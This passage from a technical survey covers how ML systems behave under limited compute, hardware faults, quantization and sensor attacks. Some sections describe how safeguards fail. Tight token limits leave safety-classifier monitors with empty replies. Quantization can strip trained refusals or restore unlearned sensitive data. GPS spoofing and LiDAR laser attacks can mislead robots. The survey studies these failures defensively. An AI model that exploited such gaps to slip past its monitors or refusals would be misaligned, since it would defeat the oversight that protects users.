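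A language model that has to stop in the middle of its reasoning may have no answer to give. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this by training models with randomly chosen limits on reasoning length, so that they learn to give a usable answer at each limit. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) proposes a score for how efficiently a model turns extra reasoning into better answers.

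### Early exit

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers, called exits, at some of its middle layers. If the confidence at an exit is above a threshold, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. Suppose 60 percent of inputs leave after a quarter of the layers and the rest go all the way through:

Average cost = 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 100% = 55%

The exits also take time to run. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Apparate* that inputs that could not leave early took about 20 percent longer than in the original network. The average time in the example is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 120% = 63 percent of the original network's. If fog lowers confidence so much that no image leaves early, the average rises to 120 percent, nearly twice what the developer planned for.

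A threshold that suits one day's inputs may not suit the next day's. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy losses of up to 23.9 percent in systems that did not keep adjusting their thresholds. Their system releases the early answer but still runs every input to the end, then compares the two answers to correct the threshold. This cut the typical delay on image tasks by 40 to 92 percent, but it saves no computation, so it would not cool an overheated phone.

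*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) adjusts the threshold without running every input through the full model. A small extra network estimates how reliable the model's confidence is at each exit, and an algorithm tries several thresholds and increasingly uses the one that best balances reliability against computation. The models ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast and lost less than 2 percent in performance. But the extra network is trained before deployment, so it may also misjudge inputs with a kind of fog that was not in its training data.

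### Nested models

A nested model contains smaller working versions of itself. The developer trains it so that it still works when it uses only part of each layer, such as the first half of the units. Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 model for phones, contains a smaller model of this kind. Halving the width of every layer cuts the multiplications to about a quarter, because the number of multiplications in a typical layer is proportional to its number of inputs times its number of outputs.

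The software can choose the model's size from the phone's current speed before processing the input, so the choice does not depend on the model's confidence. However, a slow phone then uses the small version even for hard inputs. Developers also have to test each size separately, since good results at full width are weak evidence of good results at half width.

### Cascades

A cascade sends each input to a small model first and passes it to a large one only if the small model is unsure. If the small model costs c1, the large one costs c2 and the small model settles a share q of the inputs, then

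Expected cost = c1 + (1 − q) × c2

With c1 = 1, c2 = 10 and q = 80 percent, the cascade uses 3 units of computation, compared with 10 for the large model alone. At q = 10 percent it also uses 10, and at q = 0 it uses 11. In general, the cascade saves computation only when q is greater than c1/c2.

The formula leaves out delay. A hard input takes the running time of both models, plus network time if the large one is on a remote server.

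### Failover from the cloud to the device

A robot that normally uses a remote model can keep a smaller one on board as a backup. The software usually switches to the backup if no reply arrives within a set time. If that limit is half a second, a car moving at 25 m/s travels 12.5 metres before the backup starts. For urgent tasks, it is safer to run the small model all the time and use the remote answer when it arrives, although this takes more power.

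*Failure-Resilient ML Inference at the Edge through Graceful Service Degradation* (Hanafy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem, the failure of small servers near the devices they serve. In a simulation of ten such servers, full-size backup models protected up to 10 applications, while smaller ones protected up to 17 with little loss of accuracy. A backup can also process fewer frames. One server could take over another's video at 10 frames a second, but not at 24. A backup can also run on a more distant server or in the spare time of a busy one, but both add delay.

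Hanafy and colleagues warn that lower accuracy can be life-threatening in a self-driving car. The backup is often a compressed model whose answers can differ from the original's, so it needs separate tests and perhaps a separate speed limit for the car. It must be loaded into memory before the connection fails. Running it can slow the device by heating it, so developers should choose a model that fits the speed the phone or robot can sustain.

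### Spending a limited budget on reasoning

Language models often do better if they answer a question several times and take the most common answer. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, ask how to divide a limited number of attempts among many questions. For each question x, their method picks the number of attempts b with the highest value of

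Acc(x, b) − λ × C(b)

Acc(x, b) is the chance of a correct answer after b attempts, C(b) is their cost and λ is a price per unit of computation. The developer raises λ until the average cost fits the budget. In an invented example, each attempt costs 1 and λ is 0.03:

| Question | Correct after 1 attempt | Correct after 4 attempts | Value of 1 attempt | Value of 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
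| Easy | 95% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 50% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Very hard | 5% | 6% | 0.02 | −0.06 |

Only the medium question gets four attempts. The extra ones are wasted on the easy question and hopeless on the very hard one.

In practice nobody knows these chances in advance, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small program to predict the best number of attempts for each problem. With an average of at most three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 57.5 percent of competition mathematics problems. It solved 51.7 percent when every problem got the same number of attempts, but that comparison favours the new method because the equal split could use only two per problem. With attempts assigned at random, averaging almost three per problem, it solved 53.4 percent.

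The predictor mostly uses the wording of the question, such as its length and how many numbers it contains. "What is on the table?" is worded the same whether the room is lit or dark, so a version for robots would also need a measure of image quality.

Two other systems decide how much computation to use for checking. *Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) divides a user's computing budget between searching for solutions, sampling several answers and verifying them. With GPT-5 and GPT-4o, it needed less computation to reach a given level of reliability. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) first discards reasoning steps that break fixed rules, then concentrates the checks where the model is most uncertain. On mathematics problems, it was more accurate than three standard methods while using 44 percent fewer checks.

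### How bad sensors defeat the savings

Early exit and cascades save computation by relying on the model's confidence, which is unreliable when the input is degraded. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) finds that damaged images can make the small model unsure so often that the large model has to process most of them, which uses more computation. Damage can also leave the small model confident in wrong answers, which then go unchecked. In severe cases the large model fails as well, so the extra computation doesn't improve the result.

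Fog can therefore increase the computation needed on a device that heat has already slowed, but in thicker fog the need may not increase. Qwen3-VL-2B still averaged about 80 percent internal confidence when it could only guess, so a cascade with a threshold of 75 percent would have accepted many of its guesses.

Stopping early also costs more accuracy on unfamiliar images. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) trained a network on photographs and tested it on both photographs and clip art:

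| Share of full computation | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on clip art |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 18% |
| 50% | 76% | 29% |
| 75% | 79% | 36% |

Cutting computation from 75 to 50 percent of the full amount reduced the number of correct answers by about 3 percent on photographs and 20 percent on clip art. A developer who tested only on photographs would conclude that the cut barely affects accuracy. Clip art changes how familiar objects look, much as a sensor fault does.

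In *SAFE-KD* (2026), however, confidence did fall on moderately damaged images, so carefully set thresholds sent more of them to the deeper layers. The error score was 20.9 at the end of the network, against 30.2 at the first exit. This protects accuracy but uses some of the computation that exiting early would have saved. Extra layers do not always help, though. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) reports that when a network got an ordinary test image wrong, it became more confident in the wrong answer as the image passed through more layers.

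A developer can ease the conflict by checking the image before running any model, as Ferdous recommends for small models in poor light. A good image goes through the cascade as usual. A degraded but usable one goes straight to the large model, which saves the time of running the small one. If the image is too dark for either model, the robot skips both and turns on a lamp, slows down or asks for help. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

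### Reserving computation for safety checks

When a system has more work than it can handle, some tasks have to wait. If nobody has set the order, safety checks may be among them, even if they need very little time.

In one experiment, Teper and colleagues gave the robot's computer a small task that took 10 milliseconds and had to run every 100 milliseconds. The task shared a thread with the route planner, and a thread can do only one thing at a time. When the planner worked in blocks of 4,096 steps, the task missed about 25 percent of its runs. If the task had been a check for a blocked lens, the robot would have missed about a quarter of its checks. The task missed no runs when the blocks were 256 steps or fewer, or when it had a second thread, regardless of block size.

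A token limit can disable a check completely. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used three reasoning models as monitors to rate the risk of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini gave valid scores for all 100 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 99. With a limit of 16 tokens, none gave any valid scores, because their hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and left the reply empty.

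The harm then depends on how the surrounding software treats an empty reply. Leong's software first treated it as the highest possible risk, which caused false alarms. Software that treats it as "safe" would let every harmful prompt through. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failed check.

A limit that works for ordinary prompts may also be too low for dangerous ones. For o3, half the scores were valid at 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts, but harmful prompts with an added attack string needed 117. (The experiment cannot tell whether the harm, the length or the added string made the difference.)

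These results support reserving a fixed amount of processor time only for safety checks. The developer has to reserve enough for when the processor is hot and runs more slowly. Suppose the checks take 10 of every 100 milliseconds on a cool processor. If heat halves the speed, they take 20, so the developer must reserve 20. The main model then gets 80 milliseconds at half speed, in which it can do only as much computation as a cool processor does in 40, and the developer needs a version of the model that fits within that limit.

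Half of that reserve sits idle on a cool day, but an anytime planner could use the idle time if it stops when the checks need it. Qu's results suggest that flexible checking can use less computation and work better, but those checks were meant to improve answers to mathematics problems and were used where the model was uncertain. A safety check has to catch the cases where the model is confident and wrong, and an attacker may deliberately send inputs that use up a shared budget. Setting a fixed minimum and adding flexible checks on top keeps most of the saving in computation without that risk.

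Reserving time on the same chip does not protect the checks from heat. Lu and colleagues found that for every degree the Jetson's graphics processor warmed under load, its main processor warmed by 0.86 degrees, because they share a cooling system. A separate low-power chip may be steadier. The Hailo chip ran at a constant speed while the whole system used less than 2 watts, although it was tested only in a room at about 22 °C.

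A kitchen robot short of computing power might first pause background jobs such as tidying its map, then switch to a smaller model, then move more slowly so that it travels less distance between camera frames. Throughout, it should keep computing time reserved for checking for nearby people and a blocked lens. If even those checks miss their deadline, the robot should stop.

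## When hardware changes the model's output

A hot or busy chip usually computes the same answer more slowly. The answer can change when a developer moves the model to another type of chip or compresses it to fewer bits, or when a chip has a defect. Differences in output between working chips are mostly harmless, but a defective chip can turn a small number into an enormous one without raising an error.

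### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, so values in between round to one or the other.

Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the numbers matters. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, which is exactly 1.0043:

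- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

A model adds up thousands of products to compute a single number. A GPU, the type of graphics processor that runs most large models, splits such a sum among many small processors, then combines the parts. The split depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds that Nvidia's fastest arithmetic units, called tensor cores, round in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

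Batch size also explains why a server can give two different answers to the same question, even when it is set to always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes how the software divides up each sum.

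### From a rounding error to a different answer

Rounding changes a model's text when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another setup, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". The two replies diverged from that word on because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

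Cooper and colleagues found that the two leading tokens were within about 10 percent of each other's probability at roughly one position in a hundred. The chance of a switch at any one token is small, but it adds up over a long reply. If each token has a probability p of switching and the reply has L tokens, then

P(different text) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a 0.2 percent chance of changing, a 500-token reply has a 63 percent chance of changing somewhere, and a 5,000-token reply is almost certain to change. In tests of three models on three types of GPU, 31 to 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs, depending on the model and the test.

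Different text often leads to the same final answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. These are the standard deviations of accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering:

| Test | Bfloat16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 mathematics problems) | 9.2 points | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
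| LiveCodeBench-Easy (programming) | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |

The 9.2-point variation looks alarming mainly because the test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the same test, two models that do not reason at length varied by less than 2 points.

None of the 12 setups is the correct one, and rounding noise by itself does not make a model less accurate on average. But it can change a decision when two options are nearly tied or a score is close to a threshold. For example, a robot that abstains below 70 percent confidence may, given the same input, act at 70.1 percent on the developer's computer and abstain at 69.9 percent on its own computer. Rounding also complicates accident investigations, because engineers who replay the recorded camera frames on another chip may not reproduce the robot's decision.

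Some apparent hardware differences have other causes. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for one model inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, different GPUs received different prompts. This alone produced apparent differences of up to 37.6 percent.

Calculating everything in 32 bits nearly removes the differences, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34 percent less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4 percent of replies diverge. More precision makes switches rarer but never rules them out. Cooper and colleagues found that ten times the precision leaves a tenth as many switches.

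They therefore fixed the order of addition. The layers that do most of the arithmetic then gave identical bits on all three types of GPU. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different text. Their method runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method, although it cannot use the tensor cores. Thinking Machines Lab's method keeps the order fixed across batch sizes but not across types of chip, and it slows matrix multiplication by about 20 percent.

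### Three bugs at Anthropic

Software written for a particular chip can harm a model's output more than rounding does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of answers from its model Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on AI chips from Google (TPUs), Nvidia (GPUs) and Amazon (Trainium). Two of the bugs affected only the servers with TPUs, though no chip was faulty.

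One of the TPU bugs began because some parts of the program used probabilities with 16-bit precision and others used 32-bit, so they sometimes differed on which token was the most probable, and the program dropped that token. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results.

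The other TPU bug was a configuration error that made unsuitable tokens probable, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English reply. The third bug was in routing, not arithmetic, and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long prompts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour.

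Users noticed the problems before Anthropic detected them in testing. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores hardly changed. The fault in the approximate method was also intermittent, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A developer who uses several types of chip should test the model on each of them, at the batch sizes that customer traffic will produce.

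### What quantization rounds

Rounding noise varies from run to run, but quantization changes a model once, and every later run inherits the change. A simple 4-bit method divides the weights into small blocks. It stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, together with one scale for the block, which is the largest weight divided by 7. Here are two invented blocks of four weights:

| Original weights | Scale | Stored numbers | Restored weights |
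|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 | 0.1 | 7, 3, −1, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, −0.10, 0 |
| 2.80, 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 | 0.4 | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 2.80, 0.40, 0, 0 |

When weights are quantized in blocks, one large weight makes all the others in its block less accurate, so some blocks lose more accuracy than others. Developers can also quantize the KV cache, the intermediate results a model keeps while it works through a text.

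*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports that using 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights shrinks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from about 16 gigabytes to 4.5.

### Fewer bits or a smaller model?

To fit a model on a phone, a developer can quantize a large model or choose a small one. Erol compared the 4-bit Qwen model with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters but stores them in 16 bits. The two models differ in size, precision and design, so most of the study's results cannot isolate the effect of quantization.

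The study's most striking failure came from SmolVLM2, the model that was not quantized. For objects that both models had correctly identified, Erol asked whether it was true that the object was not shown. SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed in 98 to 100 percent of cases, while the 4-bit Qwen model correctly disagreed in 49 percent of cases on one set of images and 86 percent on another.

In the study, the 4-bit model was better calibrated at writing captions, and SmolVLM2 at answering questions about pictures. On captions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points for the 4-bit model and 43 for SmolVLM2, which was underconfident. On the 2,000 questions, the gap was 44 points for the 4-bit model and 23 for SmolVLM2. The 4-bit model's average confidence on those questions was 99.9 percent, with every answer in the top confidence band, but only 55.6 percent of its answers were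 correct. Confidence that barely varies is useless for deciding when to abstain. Quantization may not be the cause, though, because Erol did not measure the 16-bit version's confidence, and short answers tend to get very high probabilities anyway.

Only one small test compares the same model at two precisions. Erol blurred 100 images and measured accuracy before and after:

| Model | Bits per weight | Clear images | Blurred images |
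|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100% | 97% |

The first two rows are very weak evidence that quantization makes the model more sensitive to blur, though Erol reads them as a sign that it does. Erol chose images that the 4-bit model and SmolVLM2 both got right when clear, so those two models scored 100 percent on the clear images by design. On the blurred images, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen did equally well.

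Stronger evidence may come from CLIP, an older type of model that matches images with text. Erol reports that Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantizing CLIP always changed its calibration, its detection of unusual inputs and its robustness, for better or worse depending on the training data and the quantization method. After quantizing a model, a developer should therefore set its thresholds for abstention and alarms again, using the quantized copy and images from the conditions in which it will operate.

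### Refusals after quantization

Quantization can also change which requests a chat model refuses. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work by Kharinaev and colleagues in which quantization removed refusals that developers had trained into a model, while the model still predicted ordinary text well. The paper also cites a study in which quantized models recovered up to 83 percent of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. This probably happens because quantization methods are designed to keep the compressed model's numbers close to the original ones, so they don't penalize a small error that disables a refusal more than one that changes nothing.

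*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes strengthens refusals instead of weakening them, and that moderate 4-bit quantization has preserved or even improved trustworthiness in some tests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the evidence on models quantized after training as inconclusive. It finds clearer evidence that quantization-aware training, in which developers train a model further to suit the lower precision, tends to make models less safe. The extra training may be partly responsible, since even harmless additional training can weaken refusals. Most of these studies tested only English.

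An average can hide such changes. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests both before and after quantization, but the quantized model answers 20 that it used to refuse and refuses 20 that it used to answer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) therefore compares the replies to each prompt before and after quantization. It also includes 450 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to detect models that begin to refuse too much.

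### One flipped bit

Rounding and quantization errors are small because they change the last digits of a number. A hardware fault can change any bit. The value of an ordinary bfloat16 number is

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

where s is the sign bit, e is the number in the eight exponent bits and f is the number in the seven fraction bits. For 0.5, s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0. Flipping a single bit gives:

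| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, so flipping it makes any such number vastly larger. Further arithmetic may then produce infinity or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), both of which software can easily detect.

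Lasting faults usually come from wear or from manufacturing defects that testing missed. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that some appear only at a certain voltage, speed or temperature, so a chip may fail under heavy work and later pass a test.

Companies have noticed such faults mainly in large training runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, it traced six of the unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or 1.4 percent, to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. The figures are from 2023 and 2024, and neither can include corruption that nobody noticed.

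Meta's figure works out to about one incident per 400 years of running a single GPU. The owner of one robot could ignore that, but at that rate a company running 100,000 robots day and night would have about five incidents a week. Robots use smaller chips in rougher conditions, so their true rate could be much higher or lower.

### What faulty chips produce

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. They ran 63 small programs and collected about 600 million corrupted values. About 51 percent had become zero, 48 percent were other valid but wrong numbers, and only 1 percent were infinity or NaN. Many of the zeros arose because a defect stopped a calculation from running and left the output memory at its initial value, which was zero in the simulation. In a real program, that memory might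 hold old data.

Fewer than 40 percent of the wrong numbers had exactly one flipped bit, although researchers had assumed single flips in many earlier experiments. Flips in exponent bits do the most damage, but they were the least common.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits during matrix multiplications while training small language models. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the model's quality. Faults were also much more harmful when they hit the gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights. In one test, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.

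### Faults that fade and faults that last

Errors that barely affect training at first can end up doing the most harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected temporary errors into different parts of two small language models during training. Such a model compares a "query" from each token with "keys" from earlier tokens to set how much each earlier token counts, then combines the "values" of those tokens. Errors in the values made the training loss jump, but this effect faded over later steps. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

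A permanent defect keeps producing errors, so training has less chance to recover. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in an Nvidia H100 GPU and replayed the resulting error patterns on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. In 57 to 76 percent of the runs, depending on the model and number format, the final perplexity was within 1 percent of normal. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) The other runs crashed or produced a worse model. These are the results for the smaller model:

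| Number format | Unaffected | Worse model | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Runs in the 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a worse model without warning. A company that can restart a crashed run might prefer crashes to unknowingly selling a damaged model.

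When errors were rare, the loss jumped and then recovered. Frequent errors visibly ruined some runs. In others, the loss settled slightly too high without any NaNs, or looked normal while the weights drifted away from those of a healthy run. Some models with almost normal perplexity still did worse on reading and reasoning tests, so watching the loss won't catch every damaged model.

All these studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones and simulated the faults, often at unrealistically high rates. They are better evidence of which errors do harm than of how often harm occurs.

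### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. Seven check bits can form 128 different patterns, enough to identify any single wrong bit among 64 data bits and the check bits themselves. An eighth check bit lets the memory detect two wrong bits, but not correct them. Adding eight check bits to every 64 data bits requires 12.5 percent more storage.

Error-correcting memory may miss errors of three or more bits, and it does not check arithmetic. If a processor calculates 58 instead of 50, the memory stores 58 with matching check bits. Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU with error-correcting memory, and it still produced all the errors they counted.

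### Checksums on matrix products

Checksums can catch some errors in the arithmetic. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, written here row by row:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to [4 6]. Multiplying this row by B gives [62 72], which must equal the column sums of the product: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. Similarly, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column gives 41 and 93, the row sums of the product.

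Now a fault turns the 50 into 58. The second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the second row to 101 instead of 93. Both are 8 too high, so the wrong number is where the second row and second column meet, and subtracting 8 repairs it.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the checks add 2n². The checks double the work when n is 2, as in this example, but add only 0.05 percent when n is 4,096. In practice the slowdown is larger, because the chip also has to read and add up the numbers. Xia and colleagues found that a published method that protects only the attention layers slowed one model by 7.7 percent and another by 37 percent.

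Because of rounding, the two ways of computing a sum rarely match exactly, so the software has to tolerate small differences, and small errors go undetected. Checksums also work poorly for operations other than multiplication and addition. Altenbernd and colleagues report that another team tried checksums on real faulty machines with little success, perhaps because the defects were outside the matrix units.

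### Repeating work, screening chips and saving checkpoints

A system can also repeat a calculation and compare the results. This doubles the work, and correcting errors by majority vote triples it. The repeat should run on a different chip, because a permanent defect can produce the same wrong number twice. But two working chips of different types may produce different results through rounding alone, so an exact comparison needs the fixed order of addition that Cooper and colleagues developed.

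Repeating only suspicious steps takes much less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues' method looks for sudden jumps in how much a step changes the weights, and redoes that step. In their tests, it restored the models to normal quality and slowed training by about 1 percent. They did not let the fault return during the repeat, though a fault caused by a permanent defect might. When Xia and colleagues tested the same idea on other models, training slowed by 11 to 12 percent and some damage remained.

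Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculation of queries and keys, where errors are hard to see and do lasting harm, and watch the other parts for unusual values. They also multiply the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the calculation and divide them again afterwards, which changes the effect of a flipped bit. Without scaling, flipping the third-highest exponent bit of a gradient of 2⁻⁴⁰ multiplies it by about 4 billion. After scaling to 2⁻²⁵, the same flip divides it by about 4 billion, which does little harm. The whole system slowed training by 1.7 percent in one model and 6.8 percent in another, and kept both close to normal even when unprotected training failed.

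| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two wrong bits in 64 | Larger memory errors and all wrong arithmetic | 12.5% more storage |
| Checksums | Errors in matrix products | Small errors and other operations | 8–37% more time for attention alone |
| Redoing suspicious steps | Errors that cause unusually large changes | Slow drift | About 1–12% more time |
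| Repeating everything on another chip | Nearly all hardware errors | Faults that both chips share | Twice the work, or three times to repair errors |
| Screening chips | Defects that are active during the test | Defects that need heat, heavy work or age | Time out of service |
| Checkpoints | Nothing by themselves | Corruption from before the save | Storage and repeated work |

After discovering a fault, engineers can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, but a gradual drift may have damaged several checkpoints by then. Screening helps most with chips that are faulty from the start. Tyagi and colleagues warn that heavy training can activate defects that would probably pass a factory stress test.

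### Faults while a model is in use

There is much less evidence on how faults affect finished models. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues found that random bit flips degraded language models' answers more than researchers had assumed, and that larger models were no more resilient. That study covered more than 13 million runs but tested only temporary faults. None of the experiments above ran a finished model on a permanently defective chip.

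How long a fault matters depends on where it strikes. A temporary error in arithmetic affects one reply or one movement, although later steps may build on it. A wrong weight in memory affects every answer until the software reloads the model. A defective circuit affects every calculation that passes through it, and a finished model has no later training steps to correct the damage. (Attackers can also cause memory errors on purpose.)

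Rejecting NaN and infinity takes almost no computation, but based on the simulations, it would probably catch only about 1 percent of the wrong numbers that a permanent defect produces. A developer can also store a checksum of the weights and check the weights in memory against it whenever the robot is idle.

The robot can also test the processor by running a fixed image through the model at start-up and every ten minutes afterwards, and comparing the output with the known result. A test that takes a tenth of a second uses less than 0.02 percent of the robot's time. The test finds only lasting faults that the image triggers, so rotating through several images, and running some of them while the chip is hot, would find more.

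## Attacks that cause or exploit degraded operation

Many of the faults described so far happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. Reduced modes attract attackers because they often leave fewer checks to fool. Suppose a car keeps driving only if its camera and radar both show a clear road, and an attacker can fool each sensor one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the attacker fools both one time in a hundred. If the car relies on the camera alone when its radar fails, an attacker who jams the radar then has to fool only the camera, which works one time in ten.

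### Why failure rates mislead

The earlier estimate that two cameras, each dark for one hour in 1,000, would both be dark for one hour in a million came from multiplying their failure rates. The full formula is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The second factor equals 1/1,000 only if the failures are independent:

| Cause of the failures | Chance that the second sensor is down when the first is | Both down |
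|---|---|---|
| Separate accidental faults | 0.1% | 1 hour in 1,000,000 |
| Fog causes a tenth of each sensor's failures | About 10% | About 1 hour in 10,000 |
| An attacker disables both | 100% | Whenever the attacker chooses |

A small shared cause makes a double failure about 100 times as common.

A single cause can disable many satellite navigation receivers, such as those that use GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, as the Iran war began. A second GPS receiver on the same ship would have been little help because it would have been exposed to the same interference.

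A backup that works differently from the main system may still not be independent of it. An aircraft's inertial system can track position without satellites, but *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains that the inertial system accumulates errors when it receives false GPS positions. It may therefore also be wrong by the time the crew switches to it.

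### Jamming and deceiving sensors

The airline association IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Most affected airliners are probably not the intended targets, since IATA identifies military forces as the main source of deliberate interference. For shipping, PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026) cites an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026.

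IATA considers spoofing riskier than jamming. Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the signal, but a false position may trigger no warning. Spoofing can also set off false "pull up" alarms in aircraft flying at a safe height. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes a pilot as saying that crews sometimes have to silence these terrain warnings. An attacker who causes enough false alarms can therefore get a crew to switch off a safety check.

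The main defence is to compare the GPS position with other evidence, such as ground-based radio beacons. Sweden's maritime authority advises ships to have at least two independent ways to find their position, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). The authority lists radar, landmarks and a compass, but has also received reports of radar interference.

An attacker can use a laser to add false points to a LiDAR scan. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, used this to make a robot miscalculate its position. Earlier attacks worked mainly in open places with few features to navigate by. The new attack caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87 percent of simulated trials on a mapped campus, compared with 23 percent for an older method. It succeeded nearly every time with a real laser indoors. The paper cites an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres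 can take a car out of its lane.

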